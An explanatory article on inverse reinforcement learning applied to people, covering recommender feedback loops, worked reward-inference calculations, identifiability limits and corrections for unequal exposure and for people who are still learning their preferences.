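# Inverse reinforcement learning applied to humans: how inferring people's preferences can change their behaviour

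## The loop between a system and the person it models

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Computer scientists began work on IRL in the late 1990s, and some have since proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values. But a system that acts on what it infers about a person changes the circumstances in which that person acts next, and may also change the person.

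Suppose a video feed offers cooking videos and news videos. It records which ones a viewer clicks, infers what she likes, uses that estimate to choose the next screen of videos, and records her clicks on the new screen. This loop has four steps: observe, infer, act, and observe again. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation study of recommender systems, models a similar loop in which the system recommends the items it scores highest, users choose, and the system retrains on their choices.

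The fourth step looks just like the first, except that the viewer is now responding to a screen based on the system's own estimate. Suppose the first screen holds 10 cooking videos and 10 news videos, and she clicks 6 cooking videos and 2 news videos, so cooking gets 75% of her clicks. The feed then shows her 15 cooking videos and 5 news videos. If she still clicks 60% of the cooking videos and 20% of the news videos, she clicks 9 and 1, and cooking's share rises to 90% even though nothing about her has changed. A program that only counts clicks would register a growing taste for cooking, an error it could avoid by dividing clicks by showings.

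### Rewards, behaviour and the inverse problem

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function.

For the viewer, the state is everything that affects what she does next, such as the videos on the screen and what she has already watched. Her actions are clicking a video, scrolling on or closing the app. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state according to how much she wants it. For example, clicking a bread video on a Sunday morning might get 3, and clicking the same video a fifth time might get −1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy has the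 highest expected total reward over time, so following it may mean accepting less reward now to get more later.

The feed has its own decision problem, in which the actions are screens of videos and the reward is whatever its builders have programmed it to count. In IRL, the unknown reward function is the viewer's. The viewer and the feed are each part of the other's environment, which is easy to overlook when only one of them appears in the equations.

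Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function, such as the score in an Atari game, and the program tries moves and repeats the ones that raise the score.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed this inverse problem in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms and two uses for them: teaching a machine a skill by example, and finding the reward function that a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising. It also identified the main technical problem, that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits all behaviour equally well, because it makes no action better than another.

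*Learning from humans* (2018), an explainer by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient, uses driving to show why a machine might infer a reward function instead of copying behaviour directly. Anyone who writes a driver's reward function by hand has to list everything that matters on the road and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. IRL estimates those weights from records of people driving. A reward function also transfers to new situations better than a policy does. On an unfamiliar road there is no behaviour to copy, but a machine with the right weights can still compute what to do. Ng and Russell called the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task.

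Helicopter flight was another early application, since a program that explores at random will crash on its first attempt. The program learns from recordings of a pilot and then flies by itself. Nobody checks whether the pilot now wants something different, and there is little reason to, because the program doesn't go back to the pilot the way a feed goes back to the same viewer every day.

### From helicopters to human values

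The larger proposal dates from 2014, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). While on sabbatical in Paris, Russell had the idea that the purpose of AI had to do with the overall quality of human experience, which raised the question of how a machine would know what that quality was. Some months later, while talking with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a meeting on AI governance, he connected this question with his earlier work, reasoning that a machine unsure what people prefer could use some kind of IRL to find out.

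By 2017 he had reduced this to three ideas, in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) published. The robot's only objective is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and the best source of information about them is human behaviour.

The case for the third idea is largely the driving argument applied more broadly. People leave things out when they state what they want. Dorsa Sadigh, who works on human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that anyone asked what a self-driving car should do will say "collision avoidance", but that a car with only this goal drives too slowly and brakes so much that its passengers feel sick. Behaviour reveals the preferences that people didn't think to mention. Russell pointed out in an essay for Edge that a great deal of behaviour is also on record. He gave the example of a household robot that watches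 its owner make coffee in the morning and learns how desirable coffee is in some circumstances. The robot learns what would be good for its owner without coming to want coffee itself.

Russell granted in the same essay that people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", so the inference would be hard in practice. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, found a less obvious flaw. Standard IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if no robot were there. But someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is and let the robot try. The paper therefore recasts the problem as a game between a human who knows the reward function and a robot that does not, with both scored by the human's reward. In this game, the robot's presence can change what the person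 does, but the person's preferences stay fixed.

### Clicks, ratings and comparisons

A system can infer preferences from a click on a cooking video in the same way as from an hour of recorded driving, though the click provides much less evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) explains this by treating every piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to pick the option with the higher reward. To learn from the behaviour, a system needs to know what the options were and which outcomes each one corresponds to.

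A robot can treat a person's feedback as a choice from a set of options. When the robot asks which of two routes looks better, the options are the two routes. When a person demonstrates a route, the options are all the routes they could have taken, though nobody lists them. Switching the robot off is also a choice, because the person could have done nothing, so the robot should conclude that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats six types of feedback this way, including ratings, where a person who gives an answer four stars has chosen four from the scale.

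Jeon and colleagues note that when the options a person chooses from aren't listed, the system may get them wrong and then infer the reward less accurately. This risk arises at every click in the feed, because the system records which 20 videos it displayed but not which ones the viewer noticed.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat assistants, works on comparisons. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the usual procedure:

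1. A pretrained language model produces candidate answers to a prompt.
2. Human evaluators look at pairs of answers and say which one they prefer.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, such that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will pick.
4. The language model is trained to produce answers that score well.

Step 3 links scores to choices with the logistic function. If two answers have equal scores, each should get half of the choices, and if one leads by a point, it should get 73%. This is the formula Jeon and colleagues use for any choice, applied to two options with the person's reliability set to 1. So an evaluator who picks the left-hand answer and a driver who brakes for a pedestrian supply the same type of evidence, although they choose from different sets of options.

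Most feeds and chat assistants do not run IRL in the strict sense, which means recovering a reward function from demonstrations, typically sequences of actions by someone assumed to act optimally or close to it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, puts IRL under learning from demonstrations and RLHF under learning from preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes some methods that learn from comparisons as an alternative to classical IRL. Even *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), which reviews post-training (the further training of a pretrained language model) in terms of IRL, lists IRL and learning from preferences as separate problems.

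Feeds are even further from inverse reinforcement learning. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses a simplified feed as a case study. The feed represents a user's past clicking as a number between 0 and 1, uses it to predict whether the user will be interested in an item, and puts the item among the top recommendations if the prediction exceeds 0.5. It predicts clicks without computing what the user wants. Clicks are tied to wants only when somebody decides that a likely click is a good result. That decision is common. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, report that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning generally use engagement, such as clicks, as the reward.

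Results about IRL proper need care when applied to a commercial feed, because a theorem that assumes optimal demonstrations does not automatically hold for a system that predicts clicks. The loop itself requires only a system that infers something about what a person wants, acts on it, and then learns from what the person does next. With chat assistants, the evaluators who compare answers may not be the people who later use the product. The loop includes users when their own reactions go back into training. Sun and van der Schaar say that OpenAI's enormous user base gives it a continuous stream of such data.

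### Four things that can change

In the earlier example, the viewer's clicks rose from 75% cooking to 90% entirely because the feed showed her more cooking videos. At least three other explanations would fit the same click record.

Her beliefs about the feed may have changed. She sees only five news videos on the screen, perhaps not the best five, so she concludes that the feed is no good for news and stops looking at that part of it. She still wants to follow the news as much as before, and she may now be getting it from the radio.

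Or only her behaviour has changed. The top row has shown nothing but cooking programmes for weeks, and she has got into the habit of tapping the first thing she sees. If someone asked what she felt like watching, she would give the same answer as a month ago.

Or she has taken up baking, partly because of the videos, and now wants cooking videos more than before. Only this last case is a preference shift, a change in what she wants.

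Someone who could experiment on the feed might tell the four causes apart. Showing the viewer ten videos of each kind again would undo an effect of options. Letting her see that the news selection had improved would undo an effect of beliefs, and shuffling the layout would weaken a habit. A rise that remained after all three changes would probably reflect a change in preference. A log of clicks doesn't include the results of such experiments. One cause can also lead to another. For example, a change in options can lead to a change in preference when a viewer who sees little news for three months loses track of the stories and becomes less interested in new episodes.

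Researchers make these distinctions differently. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* separates the items a user is aware of from the user's intrinsic preference among them. Carroll and colleagues, whose formal model lets a person's reward function change under a system's influence, group preferences, beliefs and emotions into one "cognitive state", reasoning that all of them affect how the person judges an outcome. This grouping is reasonable for studying what a system gains by influencing someone, but it is too coarse for deciding what happened to the viewer. It doesn't distinguish correcting her false belief about the news section, which is a service to her, from cultivating a taste she never asked for, which may not be.

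### The assumption under test

Reading preferences off behaviour is simplest if the preferences hold still. The usual assumption has two parts: the person's preferences are fixed, and the observer does not affect them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write it into their definitions, where the parameters of the human's reward are "static". Later work relaxed other things first. Several methods allow for people who are uncertain or who choose badly, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that these still take "the human policy to be fixed over time". (A fixed policy is a different assumption from fixed preferences, since someone who is still learning changes what they do without changing what they want.)

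Nobody seems to defend the assumption as a description of people. Russell himself told Quanta Magazine that his two major challenges were that people's preferences change and that their behaviour is far from rational. *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper by Kanwal and Tran (2026), collects the evidence against the assumption from psychology and economics. Hunger alters how patient people are. Patients favour a treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by the matching death rate. After making a choice, people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, mainly when their preferences were already weak or uncertain. If that last finding holds for videos, a click helps slightly to create the taste that the feed then infers from it. Most of this research is not about AI systems, though, and none of these three findings shows how far a real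 feed changes anyone's tastes.

A person's preferences can change independently of the system that models them or because of it, and the two kinds of change cause different problems. Suppose a viewer loses interest in cooking because she has moved in with someone who does all of it. The feed's estimate of her preferences is then out of date, but the feed can correct it by collecting new clicks and giving the old ones less weight. If the feed itself changed her taste, new clicks will not restore her earlier preferences. They may accurately record what she wants now, but they also partly reflect what the feed showed her.

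## How a person's goals are computed from behaviour

Most IRL methods infer a reward function from behaviour in four steps. A researcher picks the features of a situation that might matter to the person, writes the reward as a weighted sum of those features, and assumes a rule that connects rewards to choices. A program then searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most likely. Only this last step uses the data, and the researcher's decisions in the first three steps already determine much of the result.

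### Features and weights

Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, took these steps with 4,694 recorded visits to an archaeological museum. The museum had interactive displays on eight topics, among them food, religion and death, with three objects at each. The researchers described every situation by its topic, by which of the three objects the visitor was looking at, and by whether the visitor stayed for a short, medium or long time. That makes 14 features, and the reward for a situation s is

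R(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + … + θ₁₄f₁₄(s)

where each f is 1 if the situation has that feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each θ is a weight. Among adults, food got the highest weight of any topic (1.36) and architecture the lowest (−0.71).

The method can assign weights only to features on the list. If adults lingered at the food display because there was a bench there, the method would attribute their lingering to the food, because the list has no feature for benches.

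### From rewards to choices

The usual rule for step three is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward):

P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she picks the best option nearly every time. If a choice affects what she can do later, the formula uses the reward she gets now plus the expected value of what follows.

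Economists who study choices over time, such as when people buy and sell cars, independently arrived at the same formula, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, people always take the best option, but their choices look partly random because the observer can't see everything that affects them. This gives the same probabilities as assuming that people make mistakes. If a viewer skips a cooking video she would normally click, she may have made a mistake or she may have just eaten, and a low β can account for either.

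### Fitting the weights to taxi routes

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) devised a weight-fitting method that many later studies build on, including the museum study. They used GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns.

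A model of the drivers should at least match their average counts. Many different mixtures of routes do so, however, and the paper picks the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread mixture that still matches. The probability of a route is then

P(route | θ) = exp(θ · f(route)) / Z(θ)

where θ · f(route) is the weighted sum of the route's counts and Z(θ) adds up exp(θ · f) over all the routes under consideration. This is the Boltzmann formula with whole routes as the options and β absorbed into the weights.

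Applying the formula to whole routes rather than single turns changes the probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn. A model that applies the formula one turn at a time gives the route with its own first turn a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

The best weights are those that maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum of log P(route | θ) over the recorded routes. The program finds them by following the gradient, which turns out to be very simple:

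gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

If the recorded trips average 4 miles of interstate and the current weights predict 3, the program raises the weight on interstate miles and predicts again. It stops when the predicted averages match the recorded ones for all 22 features.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the weights on one part of the data and tested them on 7,403 other trips. Using only the start and destination, their model predicted routes that shared an average of 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, against 72.4% for the routes with the shortest expected travel time. Another IRL model, which works turn by turn, reached 77.7%, so most of the gain came from learning the weights rather than from the choice of IRL model.

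Nobody asked the drivers what they cared about, and the method's guarantee doesn't require knowing. If their true reward is some weighted sum of these features, then once the counts match, the program does as well as the drivers "regardless of the actual reward weights". This is reassuring for anyone who wants to imitate the drivers, but it also means that a good match is weak evidence of having found the weights that reflect what they value.

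Bayesian IRL starts with a prior probability for each possible reward function R and updates it using the person's choices: P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(choices | R). This gives a probability for each candidate reward function instead of a single best one.

### Ten clicks on a feed

The same procedure works on a small example. Suppose the feed shows cooking and news videos equally often, and the viewer's next ten clicks are on eight cooking videos and two news videos. If we model each click as a choice between the two kinds, with a single feature that is 1 for cooking and 0 for news, the feature's weight θ is the difference in reward between cooking and news.

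With β set to 1, the search starts at θ = 0. The model predicts 5 cooking clicks in 10, but the log has 8, so the gradient is 3 and θ should increase. At θ = 1 the model predicts 7.3, which is still too few. At θ = 1.386 it predicts 8, which matches the log, so the search stops.

There is a shortcut. In the Boltzmann formula, the odds of cooking over news are exp(β × reward difference). The observed odds are 8 to 2, or 4, so

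β × (reward of cooking − reward of news) = ln 4 = 1.386

Ten clicks give only a rough estimate of this number. It would have been 0.847 with one fewer cooking click out of the ten, and 2.197 with one more. If she had seen more videos of one kind than the other, as on the feed's second screen in the earlier example, the formula would also need to correct for that difference.

More clicks would narrow the range, but they could never separate β from the reward difference, because the probability of each click depends only on the product of the two.

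| Assumed β | Reward of cooking minus news | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | A mild preference for cooking, which she follows reliably |
| 1 | 1.386 | A stronger preference, which she follows less reliably |
| 0.5 | 2.773 | A strong preference and careless clicking |
| −1 | −1.386 | She prefers news and tends to click what she wants less |

Every row predicts eight cooking clicks in ten.

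### Why behaviour alone does not fix the reward

For any positive β, the viewer's clicks imply that she prefers cooking, which is all a feed needs to rank videos for her. The size of her preference matters when it has to be compared with someone else's. Suppose she shares the feed with her brother, who clicks news as often as she clicks cooking, 8 times in 10, and the feed must show both of them the same screen. Their click records alone can't show who would lose more by not getting their preferred videos, because that also depends on each person's β.

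Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the predictions unchanged. Li and colleagues report a weight on death of 0.65 for children and 0.13 for adults, and suggest that children are more curious about scary things. But every situation in their data has exactly one topic, so adding the same amount to all eight topic weights would not change any prediction for a visit of a given length. The children's weights are higher on seven of the eight topics. It is safer to rank the topics within each group, where death comes sixth for children and seventh for adults.

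When rewards arrive over time, even more reward functions fit the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential", a number attached to each state that can be added to the reward when the person enters that state and subtracted when she leaves. For instance, the reward function could be altered to add 5 points when a viewer opens the cooking page and subtract 5 when she goes back to the menu. Leaving discounting aside, any session that begins and ends at the menu has the same total as before, so both reward functions predict the same behaviour. But if the builders redesign the app so that viewers can close it straight from the cooking page, the altered function gives the viewer an extra reason to go there, because she can now keep the 5 points.

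The claim that a reward function transfers to new situations better than a policy does may hold for the right reward function, but the observed behaviour can't show which one is right. The lecture note describes two extra conditions that resolve this ambiguity, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, but both have to come from outside the behavioural data.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies players who respond to each other, and shows that observing one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to determine a player's exact reward. The paper instead aims to find a reward function that produces approximately the same best responses. Such a function is enough to predict the player's behaviour, but not to judge whether the player is better off.

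The minus sign in the table's last row is harder to rule out. Watching someone in enough different environments would remove the ambiguity about potentials if she acted optimally, but it would not show whether she did. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever turns wants into actions, including every bias and lapse. They prove that even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function would fit the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

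At least three accounts fit the viewer's clicks perfectly. She may want nothing and click by reflex, she may want exactly what she clicks on and never err, or she may dislike everything she clicks on and always choose what she likes least.

Preferring the simplest account doesn't help when simplicity is measured, as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The three odd accounts are about as short as an account can be, because each is little more than the record of behaviour. A sensible account also has a reversed version of almost the same length, because it takes only two minus signs to turn "likes cooking and chooses well" into "dislikes cooking and chooses badly".

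The argument about the reversed twin requires only a programming language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length. The further claim, that the sensible account is longer than the odd ones, is less secure and is presented as a conjecture. It depends on how much detail an accurate description of human irrationality would need. For example, seeing an irrelevant number first changes how much people are willing to pay for goods, and a full description would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

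One proposal is to build in "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation can't supply these, but people evidently share some of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. A program that fixes β above zero already makes one such assumption, that people tend to choose what they prefer. Few would object to it for a viewer choosing a recipe at noon, but some viewers who have watched forty short videos by one in the morning might say themselves that they keep clicking things they would rather not watch.

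### Wrong models of the person

Even when β is positive, a program can be wrong about a person in many ways. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe mistakes about what a person can do, what she knows and what she is planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting her passwords, the program may infer that she intends to keep resetting them.

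In one worked example, an imaginary person called Alice has nine days to do a tedious piece of work and does it on the ninth. The example applies Bayesian IRL to her daily choices under two models. In the first, Alice is rational apart from random noise. A rational agent would do the work on the first day or never, so after six idle days this model put the probability that the result wasn't worth the effort to her close to 1. When she finished on the last day, that probability returned to about its starting value, because noise was now the model's best explanation for the whole sequence. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and rewards, and under it the probability that the result wasn't worth the effort never became high.

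A model can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about her goals. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her goal could be right every day, but a few small errors elsewhere would bring it below 99%. A reasonable objection is that people working towards a goal behave in distinctive ways, which would show up in more detailed predictions. Steinhardt and Evans reply that this approach had already failed in language modelling, where models that treated text as a plain sequence of words had done better than models built around grammatical structure.

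Long-term plans are especially hard to infer from the available records. Web services mostly hold short records of many people, and when they have years of data on one person, it covers only what she did online. If a student reads course notes every evening, the log contains the reading but probably not the exam she is studying for.

These errors become more serious when a system acts on the result. In *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) infer users' reward function from logs, then change the system step by step so users can collect more of that reward. They assume that users behave almost optimally and roughly agree on what is useful. They tested the method only in simulation, where a researcher can make both assumptions true. If such a system had data only from Alice's first six days, it would make relaxing easier for her.

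The obvious remedy is a better model of the person. Reddy, Dragan and Levine built one that accounts for mistaken beliefs in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). They reason that an action that looks foolish may be sensible given what the person believes about how the world works. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may have braked correctly for a dry one. Their model keeps the Boltzmann formula but computes the value of each action from the consequences the person expects instead of the real ones.

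The method first infers people's beliefs from tasks with a known goal, where any odd behaviour is evidence about what they believe. It then holds those beliefs fixed and infers what people want on new tasks. In a simulated grid world, IRL could learn the rewards of users with wrong beliefs only when it used the inferred beliefs. Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags, and the inferred beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did.

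This method handles cases like the closed café, but it requires knowing what people wanted on the training tasks. Reddy and colleagues found that the right beliefs are usually too hard to learn without tasks with known goals. Even with them, several sets of beliefs tend to fit equally well. For example, a player's actions on a single task are consistent with a belief that every button leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks and assume that beliefs don't stray too far from the truth. The known goals supply the information that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour can't provide. A feed's builders could try something similar by asking viewers to find a particular video. The method also assumes that beliefs are stable, so it suits practised users better than people who are still learning.

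### What IRL studies of social media users found

Most IRL work assumes that people are maximising something. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, tested this on about 140,000 YouTube videos published between 2007 and 2015. They treated everyone who responded to a category of videos, such as gaming or news, as a single decision-maker. This decision-maker uses some attention to estimate roughly how popular a video is, then responds with few or many comments and some mix of likes and dislikes.

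In 10 of the 18 categories, which contained 90% of the videos, the responses were consistent with maximising some utility function (economists' term for a reward function). The other eight categories narrowly failed this test. The fitted functions predicted commenting behaviour with 83% accuracy.

The pass rate depends heavily on how much freedom the planner has. Hoiles and colleagues found 10 categories that passed when they left the cost of attention almost unrestricted. With a standard formula for that cost, only two passed the strict test, though the other eight came close. The decision-maker in the model is also a group of people, so the fitted function may not describe any one of them.

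Das and Lavoie (2014), in *The Effects of Feedback on Human Behavior in Social Media*, modelled individuals without assuming that they were good at getting what they want. They collected 174,783 contributions by 1,696 users of Reddit, a site divided into topical communities called subreddits. In their model, each user has a propensity to post in each subreddit and chooses it with probability proportional to that propensity. Feedback on a post raises the propensity for that subreddit, older feedback fades, and part of each reward goes back to the interests the user started with. The reward is a weighted sum of the post's votes, its replies, and a fixed amount for posting.

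In the model, votes had a higher weight than replies, perhaps because a reply can be hostile. About 62% of contributions were attributed to what had happened after earlier posts, and the rest to users' initial interests. The model also predicted a user's next subreddit better than the alternatives, including one that re-estimated each user's interests from their last 25 contributions.

The fixed amount was surprisingly large, and it has two possible explanations. Posting in a subreddit may strengthen a user's interest in it, or the post may only reveal an interest that had already grown. Das and Lavoie lean towards the first explanation because more prominent posts came with larger shifts, but they point out that users who are already committed may post more prominently. The study observed feedback and did not randomise it, so the weights on votes and replies are ambiguous in the same way.

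*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) found that positive feedback did not lead users to write more, and that users who received no feedback were the most likely to leave. The two studies are compatible because Das and Lavoie modelled where people post, not how much. Votes could draw a user from one subreddit to another without increasing her total number of posts.

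In the Reddit model, "reward" means whatever shifts a user's later posting, which may not be what she would say she wants. It is more useful than her stated wants to someone trying to change what she posts. Das and Lavoie simulated 100 users with the fitted parameters and four communities, one of which began with a tenth of the activity. Without intervention, that community's share shrank to about 4%. They then added nine accounts that posted only there and upvoted every new comment for the first 200 rounds. In some runs, the simulated users still spent more than half their time in that community 500 rounds after the nine accounts had stopped.

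## Errors when the person is learning or sees only some options

An observer who assumes fixed preferences can misread someone who sees more of some options than others, or someone who is still learning what she likes. Unequal exposure is the easier problem to correct. Suppose a viewer likes cooking and news videos equally, but her feed shows four cooking videos for every news video. If she clicks at random, 80% of her clicks go to cooking. The earlier ten-click calculation assumed equal exposure, so it would give her the same reward difference as a viewer who does prefer cooking, 1.386.

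### Correcting for exposure

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a choice model that takes exposure into account. It multiplies the usual Boltzmann term for each kind of item by that kind's share of what the feed showed:

P(kind) = share × exp(β × reward) / sum of share × exp(β × reward) over all kinds

When the ordinary Boltzmann formula treats each video as a separate option, we find the probability of a click on each kind of video by adding up the probabilities for the videos of that kind. Sixteen cooking videos then get four times as many clicks as four equally appealing news videos.

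With two kinds of video, the correction is a subtraction:

β × (reward of cooking − reward of news) = ln(click odds) − ln(exposure odds)

For the indifferent viewer this is ln 4 − ln 4 = 0. The correction also gives the same estimate on both screens for the viewer whose clicks rose from 75% to 90% cooking when the feed showed her more of it. On the balanced screen, her 6 cooking clicks and 2 news clicks give ln 3 = 1.099. On the screen of 15 cooking and 5 news videos, her 9 cooking clicks and 1 news click give ln 9 − ln 3, which is also 1.099. Without the correction, the estimate would have doubled to 2.197 on the second screen.

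The formula can't estimate the reward of a kind of video that the feed never shows, because a share of zero gives zero clicks whatever the reward. It also assumes that the viewer always clicks something, but adding a "none of these" option would remove that assumption.

A bigger assumption is that the choice model is right. Carroll and colleagues argue that some such assumption is nearly unavoidable, because an observer who knew neither how preferences change nor how they produce clicks would have too little information to infer them. In simulation, their estimates of preferences stayed fairly accurate when they gave the method somewhat wrong values of β, and got worse as the error grew. A wrong choice model also predicted clicks less well, which is useful because the operators of a real feed can check its predictions of clicks but not its estimates of preferences. The check isn't conclusive,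 since different preferences can sometimes lead to the same predicted clicks.

### Options the person never noticed

The formula should use each type of video's share of what the viewer considered, which may differ from its share of what the feed displayed. Suppose a screen has ten cooking and ten news videos, but the top row has four cooking videos and one news video, and the viewer never scrolls past it. If she is indifferent, 80% of her clicks still go to cooking. The whole screen is balanced, so a correction based on it changes nothing, and the observer again estimates her preference for cooking over news at 1.386 instead of zero.

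*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

In simulations of several versions of this error, a person demonstrates a route through a small grid world and a robot infers the reward. The effects varied a lot, but the median loss was zero in every version because the robot's mistaken beliefs usually led it to the same behaviour as correct ones. A robot that assumed the person had more options than she did tended to be too uncertain, while one that assumed fewer tended to be too certain. The worst losses came when the two sets of options only partly overlapped and only the robot thought the best option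 was available. In the extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst possible one for her true reward, so the robot infers nearly the opposite of what she wants.

A small mismatch between the routes the simulated person considered and those the robot assumed she considered led the robot to learn a very inaccurate reward function. In one grid, she considered only routes that ended at the goal square, while the robot's model allowed any route. One route avoided the lava entirely but didn't end at the goal, so she never considered it and demonstrated a long route that touched the lava. The robot treated the safer route as one she had rejected.

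Assuming that a viewer noticed every video her feed displayed overestimates how many options she considered. Records of how far she scrolled would help, but they wouldn't show which videos she looked at.

### Why random screens help

When a feed retrains on the clicks it receives, a viewer's exposure and her clicks tend to rise together. The correction can separate the two only if the choice model and the recorded shares are right. Randomizing what appears on screen makes the estimate less dependent on either.

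Suppose the feed replaces one screen in twenty with a screen that shows equal numbers of cooking and news videos in random order, whatever the viewer clicked before. On these screens, 60% of her clicks go to cooking in January and 75% in March. The mix of videos is the same in both months, and neither kind gets the top row more often on average, so the rise in the log-odds of a cooking click, from 0.405 to 1.099, reflects some change in the viewer. That change could be in her habits or her beliefs about the feed rather than her preferences, and a few random screens can't show whether the feed caused it.

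To find out whether the feed caused the change, the builders need a comparison group. Carroll and colleagues propose using people whose feed is always random, which removes the system's own choices, and they call the changes in this group "natural preference shifts". The ideal group would be people who could see and consider all the available content, but nobody can collect data on such people.

The comparison group matters because preferences can drift without any steering. In one simulation, users with a random feed drifted in one direction, while recommenders that maximised engagement pushed similar users the other way. Comparing the second group only with its own starting point would have missed the drift that the recommenders reversed. A random feed isn't neutral, however, because it reflects the catalogue it draws from. The simulation spread content evenly across all kinds, but a random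 feed from a catalogue that is four-fifths cooking would mostly show cooking.

Varied past exposure also helps a system predict preferences under a new feed. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on simulated histories in which half the users saw screens chosen at random from many lopsided mixes, and the other half mostly saw balanced ones. The model predicted preferences about as well as a calculation based on the exact rules for how the simulated users changed. Real logs may have much less variety, and real people may change in more complicated ways than the simulated ones.

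### A person who is still learning

Suppose a new viewer clicks on cooking and news videos about equally for a week, then comes across bread videos and clicks on little else. She may have had the same tastes all along and only now discovered them. If so, an observer who assumes that she always knew what she liked will either average the two periods or record a change in her tastes that didn't happen.

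Learning can also make people's preferences easier to infer. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give an example with two buttons. One usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the fruits are swapped. Someone who knows the buttons well shows which fruit she prefers by which button she presses. But if the fruits are swapped half the time, both buttons are equally likely to produce either fruit, so her choice doesn't show which she prefers.

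A learner's first press is uninformative because she doesn't know what the buttons do. Her second press depends on how she liked the first fruit. If she got an apple and presses the same button again, she probably likes apples, and if she switches, she probably prefers bananas. The second press is equally informative however often the fruits are swapped, because she is reacting to the fruit she got. When the buttons are reliable, the settled person reveals more than the learner does.

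Giles and Chan also constructed four reward functions that lead a settled person to behave in exactly the same way, like the earlier example of points for entering and leaving the cooking page. An observer watching a settled person could therefore never tell which of the four was true. After watching a fairly consistent learner (β = 5) for up to 500 rounds, however, the observer was almost certain, because the learner's early reactions differed between reward functions.

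In a grid world with 25 possible reward functions, an observer could get more information from a learner than from someone who had finished learning when choices were noisy (β = 2), but less when choices were reliable (β = 10). Someone who has finished learning mostly shows what she thinks is best to do, while a learner also shows how she feels about worse outcomes as she comes across them.

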